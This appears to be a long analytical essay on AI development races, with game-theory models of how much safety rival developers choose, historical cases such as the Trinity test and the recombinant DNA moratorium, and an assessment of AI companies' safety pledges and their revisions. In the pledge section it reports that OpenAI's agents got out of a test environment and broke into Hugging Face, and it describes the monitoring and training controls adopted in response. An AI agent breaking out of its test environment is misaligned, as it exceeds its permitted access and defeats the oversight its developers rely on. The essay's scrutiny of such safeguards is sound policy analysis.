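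A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as the disaster.

The teams settle on safety levels from which none could gain by changing its own level alone (a Nash equilibrium). The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting εse/µ equal to ε/n gives

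s = µ/(en),

or total safety if µ is at least en. Because of the 1/n, shared exposure restrains a team less as the field grows. A team's own carelessness can kill it only if it wins, and each extra rival makes that less likely.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the last case the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

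| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams increases the danger, and in most situations so does adding more teams. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The three researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their position. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

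The percentages mean little for real companies, since nobody has measured their µ or e. The model's teams also choose their safety level only once and cannot leave the race. But enmity probably plays the same role among real developers. When e is 0, losing the race does a team no harm, and shared exposure to catastrophe leads every team to choose total safety. When e is higher, the effect of shared exposure depends on how bad developers think defeat is compared with death. A founder who would lose only money has low enmity, while one who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent dictatorship may consider it almost as bad as dying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

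Later models predict different amounts of restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophic loss is the same whoever moves first (a equals r), so it cancels out of each side's decision about when to move, leaving only the advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. The leader's restraint is effective here because the danger depends only on the more capable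 firm, so a is well above r for whichever firm is in front. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since one can then build a larger lead before the other responds.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race among three companies, each of which bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A rule common to all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4 per cent. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

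However, Gan set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing companies would choose to put half their computing power into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race at such a risk. It isn't evidence that real companies would do so.

### Why optimists end up building

Everyone in these models agrees about how dangerous the technology is, but real developers don't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value by more in larger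 groups.

Suppose an action's true value is −1 and an agent's typical error in estimating it is 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five, even though none of them is selfish or biased. Altruism and shared exposure do not remove the problem, because an agent who thinks the action is safe does not expect it to harm anyone.

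Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent ask what the action would be worth if she were the most optimistic person able to take it. In one version of their model, each agent should act only if her estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. They doubt that people can usually do such calculations and suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to a majority vote.

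They also mention that some people lack the means to take the action only because they once judged it a bad idea. This complication seems important for AI. A researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to found a company to build it, so a vote among the heads of AI companies would leave her out.

Some of these executives, like Amodei, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but they can still be optimists about their own companies. The decision to build depends on *a* − *r*, the risk the company adds, and an executive can think *a* is high while believing that her company adds little to the danger or reduces it. I expect the industry to select for that belief more strongly than for the belief that AI is safe.

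Like the earlier calculations for several developers, the model assumes independence, but AI companies read much the same research and hire from one another. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects that history doesn't support the general warning against acting alone. Bostrom and his co-authors partly concede this, since much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, but they reply that the successes may just be easier to remember. The historical balance is in any case a poor guide to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

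### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider a risk of killing everyone, themselves included. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. They concluded that only further experiments could rule out the reaction.

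Compton took the danger seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been greater than about three in a million.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But before the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project who watched the explosion, wrote that the light lasted so long he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

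In 1946 Teller and two colleagues argued in a report that, even on pessimistic assumptions, burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still called for more work because the experimental evidence was unsatisfactory. Wiescher and Langanke describe how researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed.

The Trinity test is the purest case of personal exposure. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that most of the senior scientists with prominent roles in the test were in nearby bunkers, but a burning atmosphere would have killed them wherever they were. They also could not reason that a rival would take the same risk anyway, because Germany had surrendered in May and no other country was close to a test. In the decision rule, *r* was near zero and the full value of *a* counted.

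The physicists investigated the risk in the middle of a war, which is evidence that shared exposure makes people careful. But they went ahead without the experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had thought necessary. That October, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

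We can't tell what the Manhattan Project scientists would have done if Bethe's estimate had been one in a hundred. The lower end of Amodei's range for AI, 10 per cent, is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. AI developers also have no equivalent of the physics of heat loss that would let them calculate an upper bound.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists facing a less extreme danger did stop. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Bostrom and colleagues recount that a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium in mid-1974, which held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Participants broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the research. In June 1976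 the US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. At that point the technique was not known to have harmed anyone.

The scientists were at risk themselves, since people who handle dangerous bacteria are likely to be among the first infected. Paul Berg, who led the call for a moratorium, had already postponed his own plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. This is the best historical evidence that researchers who share a risk will hold back, but several things made holding back easier for them than it would be for an AI company.

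The moratorium applied to everyone at once, so nobody who complied had to watch a rival publish first. It lasted less than a year. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the later guidelines. There was also very little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first prominent company to exploit the technique, wasn't founded until April 1976. So B was small, and collective agreement lowered both r and a.

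### Bank chiefs and a submersible

The heads of large banks had a great deal of money at stake before the financial crisis of 2008. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to the share price, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered very large losses. This suggests that they hadn't knowingly gambled with their banks, and that their shareholdings didn't help them see the danger.

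Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann disputed the view that executives were ruined along with their firms. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), they calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. These totals were well above the value of the shares the executives had held in 2000, so they came out ahead despite losing a great deal when the two investment banks collapsed. On this account, their pay could have encouraged excessive risk.

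The two studies are compatible, because executives can cash out one fortune and still lose another that they failed to protect. But both studies cover only financial exposure. Bankers can cash out some of their gains each year before a crash, and AI executives can do the same with their shares, but they can't protect their lives this way. The bank studies are therefore weak evidence about what people do when they expect to die if they are wrong.

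Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, did stake his life on his company's submersible, which had a carbon-fibre hull and took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In 2018 the company dismissed its director of marine operations after he reported safety concerns, and more than three dozen specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. He declined to have an independent body certify the submersible. It imploded in June 2023 with Rush at the controls, killing all five people aboard. The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that OceanGate had failed to deal properly with signs of hull damage after its 2022 expedition.

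No rival's dive could have killed Rush, so r was zero and self-interest should have restrained him fully. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the same assumption in its model of an AI race, where the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. Those developers have a stronger reason for caution than they would if rivals could kill them too. Rush went ahead because he thought the hull was safe, and his willingness to dive in it was evidence of his sincerity but not of his judgement. An AI executive who says she would never release something that might kill her own children may be just as sincere, but that would not be evidence that her judgement is sound.

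Stockton Rush's death in the Titan submersible is a single case, and we know about it because the hull failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often personal exposure fails as a safeguard. Victor Vescovo, an investor who piloted his own submersible to the deepest point of each of the five oceans in 2018 and 2019, had the classification society DNV GL certify it. Either man would have died if his hull had failed, but only Vescovo had an outside body check his judgment that it was safe.

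## Public safety pledges and industry self-regulation

AI executives are themselves exposed to the danger of their products, and they have publicly promised to handle it carefully. Their companies signed commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have published safety frameworks that specify when they would hold a model back. These promises are evidence against the prediction that developers will go ahead despite warnings only if developers that would go ahead are less likely to make such promises than developers that would hold back.

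### What a signature reveals

A forecaster can measure the predictive value of a pledge with a likelihood ratio. Let H stand for "the company will hold back a dangerous model after a warning" and S for "the company signs the pledge". The ratio is

P(S given H) / P(S given not H),

or how much likelier firms that will hold back are to sign than firms that will not. Multiplying the odds of H before the signature by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

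Suppose 90 per cent of the firms that will hold back sign a safety pledge, and so do 80 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio for signing is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If a company signs, a forecaster who thought it equally likely to hold back or go ahead should raise the probability of holding back only from 50 to 53 per cent. A refusal to sign is stronger evidence. Its ratio is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which would lower the probability to 33 per cent.

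If only 10 per cent of the firms that will go ahead signed, the ratio would be 9 and a signature would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. So the value of a pledge depends on what keeps insincere firms from signing. Such a firm gains something, g, from looking responsible. It also runs a risk q that somebody will catch it breaking its word, in which case it pays a penalty F. It signs if

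g > qF.

Suppose looking responsible is worth $50 million to a firm, and the penalty if it is caught breaking a safety pledge is $1 billion. A firm that doesn't intend to keep the pledge will still sign it unless it sees at least a one-in-twenty chance of being caught. Outside verification raises that chance, and the law or the market sets the penalty. The expected penalty is the product of the two, so a heavy penalty is useless where nobody checks. Precise wording also raises the chance of being caught, since nobody can prove that a firm broke a promise to be "responsible".

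An upfront burden helps only if it is greater for firms that intend to cheat. On-site inspections are a good example, because a company with little to hide loses little from them.

A pledge can predict restraint because careful firms sign it, or because signing makes firms more careful. The ratio combines the two effects. A forecaster doesn't need to separate them, but a government deciding whether to ask for pledges needs to know whether they change how firms behave.

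### Cigarettes and chemicals

A few weeks after their December 1953 meeting, American cigarette manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced a committee to fund research on smoking. They set up the committee, but outsiders had no way to check whether the companies put health first, especially as the companies hid much of their own research. In 2006, the US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded the public.

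The manufacturers therefore kept the precise promise, which cost them little, but broke the broad one, which might have ruined them. Of the six largest, all but Liggett & Myers signed. All six kept selling cigarettes, so the case can't show how often firms that hold back sign such pledges. But since five of the six firms that went ahead had signed, signing could be at most 1.2 times as likely among firms that hold back as among those that go ahead, even if every firm that holds back signs.

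After the Bhopal disaster, the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required all its members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. Membership was therefore weak evidence against good environmental performance, with a likelihood ratio below 1. The association could expel members for ignoring the codes, but King and Lenox reported that it had never done so.

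Firms chose whether to join, however, so members' slower progress might reflect the kind of firm that joined rather than the programme itself. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) with instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate the part of membership unrelated to how much a plant would have polluted anyway. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1988 and 2001, so the estimated increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

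The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a 69 per cent reduction. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news the same day, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, over many years. On that reading, a voluntary code helps firms avoid harms they already wanted to avoid. An AI developer may then more reliably keep a promise to stop its models from stealing its secrets than a promise to protect people outside the company.

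### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most favourable case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open and the control room's instruments gave contradictory readings. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators routinely worked around minor faults, but nobody systematically reported or analysed these workarounds, so what the operators knew never reached the people who could have acted on it. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

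Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could end the whole industry. INPO sent inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, to grade each plant every year or two. The chief executives heard the grades together once a year, and the industry's mutual insurer considered them when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could close a plant, backed up this self-regulation.

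The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to give its criticism force. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

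Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of how badly reactors are running, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, the accident that led to INPO's creation. Because every utility was a member, observers could learn nothing about a particular utility from its membership. INPO's grades were informative, but it kept them confidential.

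Like the utilities, AI companies could all face restrictions after a disaster at one of them. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a plant manager could tell another utility how he had fixed a valve without losing customers. An AI developer that shares what it knows about a model may be helping a direct competitor. Engineers also understood the dangers of the utilities' plants fairly well, and a regulator could shut the plants down.

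### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and report publicly on what their models can do.

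In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent.

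Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies met at most two of the three indicators each, which caps the average at 20.8 per cent.

These scores measure disclosure, and they can be too low or too high. A company that guards its model weights well may score low because it says nothing about its safeguards for security reasons. Other points were too easy to earn. Several firms satisfied the commitment on labelling AI-generated images and sound because none of their products generated either. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues blame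 much of this on vague wording, and recommend that companies publish reports showing what they did differently because of a commitment.

Without such reports, or companies outside the scheme for comparison, the study can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. A more basic limit for predicting releases is that none of the 30 indicators covers whether a company ever withheld a model. A company could score 100 per cent and still release a system that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, provided it published the results.

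The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, addressed deployment much more directly than the White House commitments had. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, signed the Seoul ones. It had only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline and finished it that August.

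This is a promise about H itself, so breaking it would be serious. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Where nobody else decides whether a company has crossed its thresholds, q is low even though the promise sounds precise. The value of the Seoul commitments therefore depends on what the companies wrote in their frameworks and how they later revised them.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

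In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities, classed as "High" or "Critical", without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also promised to lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

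The condition about overall risk closely resembles the decision rule for a self-interested executive, who counts only the risk that her company adds, *a* − *r*, against building. Once a rival has released something dangerous, *r* is high and the added risk is small, so OpenAI could meet the condition just when the world had become more dangerous. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival does limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to go below another, so they could not start a cycle of undercutting each other's safeguards. But a single careless company without such a clause could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

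In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified each clause of the framework by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands a given action. They found that the framework requests tests for a few kinds of risk and demands none. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group.

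Coggins and colleagues' overall verdict follows almost automatically from their method. They remark that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but this is true of every published policy, so the verdict would be the same for a strict policy as for a lax one. They also treat the board's Safety and Security Committee as compromised because the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on it, but he had left it in September 2024, and the board can reverse his decisions. Their more useful finding is that everyone with the power to stop a release belongs to the company or its board.

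Anthropic initially pledged more than most developers. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version tied required safeguards to levels of capability and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without the pledge to pause. Its main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

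Critics and defenders disagree about how firmly Anthropic had committed itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, correctly points out that earlier versions had warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without them, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. But the insider also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was giving up the option to change course.

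A reader discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model "if needed" until safeguards were in place. The reader thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. It is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise that is implicit in one passage and conditional in another. People who took the promise as firm overestimated how strongly it indicated that the developer would pause.

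In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will release models when it finds its own arguments for release reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He also credits the policy with strengthening Anthropic's safeguards, prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and leading California and New York to put the idea of a framework into law. A pledge can therefore do some good even if it does little to predict what its author will do under pressure.

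Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a similar case for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise sets no threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell when the condition had been met.

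### Learning and erosion

A developer can reply that never revising a policy would be foolish. Anthropic wrote its first one in 2023, before anyone had much experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, and a company that learned nothing in three years would be more worrying than one that changed its rules. Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from erosion by whether revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves.

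Timing alone can't show whether a rival's launch prompted a company to revise its safety pledge. If rivals launch important models at random, about once a month on average, 63 per cent of revisions will come within a month after a launch by chance. It also helps to look at whether the company loosened or tightened its rules, and at the reason it gave.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
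|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards to a rival's | Looser | Another developer might release a dangerous system |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Looser | It would fall behind if it slowed down |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI tightened its rules for training and monitoring | Tighter | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
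| November 2026 | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with AI research | Tighter | To guard against AI improving itself without human intervention |

OpenAI's changes in the second half of 2026 look the most like learning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, described training its frontier models with no live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These measures address the July failure, in which agents got out of a test environment. They also cost money every day, so they are better evidence of intent than signing a pledge, although the description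 of them is the company's own.

Both of the looser revisions refer to rivals, and neither company justified its revision with evidence that its models had become safer. According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's reasons, the company had learned before February 2026 that its policy did not create agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments were acting slowly. These are lessons about other people's behaviour. The revision would still count as erosion on Barkett and colleagues' test, even if someone at Anthropic sincerely regards it as learning.

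The motive hardly matters for predicting releases, because a company that loosens its rules when rivals have not tightened theirs will probably release more when rivals do, whether its managers regret the change or welcome it. However, four revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and these are the ones that attracted attention.

Dropping a pledge was also a poor predictor of what Anthropic did next. Nine months after the revision, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No published rule required either step at the time, and Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week delay.

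Since the revision, Anthropic has also published goals with deadlines. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished one in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an in-house method for bypassing its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, one that worked at least as well as the efforts of all the outsiders it pays to try. This promise is much more precise than the old one, and by its own assessment Anthropic kept it. But a company can keep a promise to do research without ever holding back a product.

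### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

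Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories and the administration disagree about what it achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

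The five leading American developers all signed, so a forecaster can't use the signatures to judge which of them is more likely to hold back a model. What they do next could be more informative. On 3 December officials and companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

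The Accord's auditors are its closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors, and embedded evaluators could see more than a visiting auditor does. But each company hires its own auditor and can look for another if it dislikes the findings. The utilities could not choose a different INPO, and their insurer and regulator were both ready to act on its findings. The Accord sets no consequences for a bad audit and leaves binding statutes for later.

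The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might penalize AI companies that break their safety pledges. It is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated a broken public promise as a form of deception. In 2012 it placed Facebook under an order because the company had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If the commission took the same view of AI safety, a company that announced controls it did not have would risk legal action, and a more precise description of those controls would make the case easier to prove.

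## How soon harm appears and whether it can be traced

Courts and regulators can penalise a firm for a dangerous product only after somebody notices the harm and connects it with the product. With asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol, this took decades. The usual explanation is that the harm was "slow and diffuse", which covers four properties that a product can have separately. If that explanation is right, firms should behave better when harm is quick and obvious.

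Latency is the time between exposure to a product and the appearance of harm. A long latency weakens a firm's reason to stop selling the product, because the firm earns revenue now and pays compensation much later. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, a $1 billion liability due in 35 years has a present value of about $68 million. The managers who approved the product will probably have retired before the liability is due.

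Visibility is whether anyone notices that something has gone wrong. A child who loses a few IQ points to leaded petrol looks like any other child, so the parents don't know there is anything to complain about, and the company's staff never see anyone hurt.

Attribution means showing that a particular product caused a particular harm. While the cause is in doubt, a firm can deny responsibility, and its managers may believe the denial. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* notes that corporations bear few of the costs of the harm they cause unless victims win compensation or someone restores the damaged environment, and that even then insurance may cover much of the bill.

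Harm is concentrated when it falls on people others can identify. If a product costs a million people $10 each, hardly any of them will sue, but one person who loses $10 million almost certainly will. A victim with a name and a photograph also attracts sympathy and press coverage that a statistic does not.

| Harm | Delay | Visible? | Traceable? | Identifiable victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | Usually 20 to 50 years | Yes | Yes, because it is very rare otherwise | Yes |
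| Lung cancer from asbestos | Decades | Yes | Mostly through statistics, since smoking also causes it | Seldom |
| Lower IQ from leaded petrol | Years | No | Only through statistics | No |
| Overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine | Seconds to weeks | Yes | Yes, but the maker disputed it for ten months | Yes |
| Fires in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone | None | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes |

### Common harms and signature diseases

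Attribution is hardest when a product slightly increases a harm that happens anyway. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 suffers some harm each year, and a product raises the rate by 20 per cent, to 1.2 in 1,000. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of people needed in each group, users and non-users, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

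where p₁ is the rate without the product, p₂ is the rate with it, and 7.85 follows from the chosen 80 and 5 per cent. The answer is about 430,000 people per group. If the product doubled the rate, 23,500 would be enough.

Even a successful study would not show which users the product had harmed. Among 430,000 users, about 516 would suffer the harm, but 430 of them would have suffered it without the product, so the chance that the product caused any one case is one in six. American civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the product more likely than not caused their harm. In 1995, in a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court held that this meant showing the drug more than doubled the risk. Under that rule, the firm might never have to pay any of the 86 people its product harmed.

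A few cases can be enough to trace a harm to its cause if the disease is otherwise very rare. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic oestrogen, believing it prevented miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had almost never seen at that age. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES while pregnant. The researchers matched each patient's mother with four other mothers, and none of those 32 had taken it. If DES were irrelevant, the mother who took it would be equally likely to be any of the five in her group. The chance that all seven would be patients' mothers is (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

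The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women later that year. According to the European Environment Agency, between four and seven cases were enough to justify prompt regulation of DES, vinyl chloride (which caused a rare cancer in workers) and the pesticide DBCP (which reduced men's sperm counts). A signature disease makes harm easier to trace, but it doesn't make the harm appear sooner. The DES daughters were in their teens or early twenties when they fell ill, and by then doctors had been prescribing the drug for about three decades.

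Firms do not always stop selling a product when harm is traced to it. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is so rare in people who have not breathed asbestos that doctors treat it as a sign of exposure. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 33 cases, nearly all in people who had lived or worked near asbestos mines or handled the fibre. World production of asbestos still kept growing until the late 1970s. Lawsuits eventually became expensive for the makers and drove Johns-Manville, the largest in America, into bankruptcy in 1982. By then the company could not undo the exposure of its customers' workers, who had inhaled the fibres in the 1940s.

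### A radiation machine and a telephone

If firms kept selling harmful products because the harm was slow to appear and hard to trace, a firm whose product does fast, visible harm should stop selling it. Boeing's 737 MAX is an exception, since it stayed in service after its first crash. The Therac-25 is a more instructive exception because its maker spent so long disputing what had happened.

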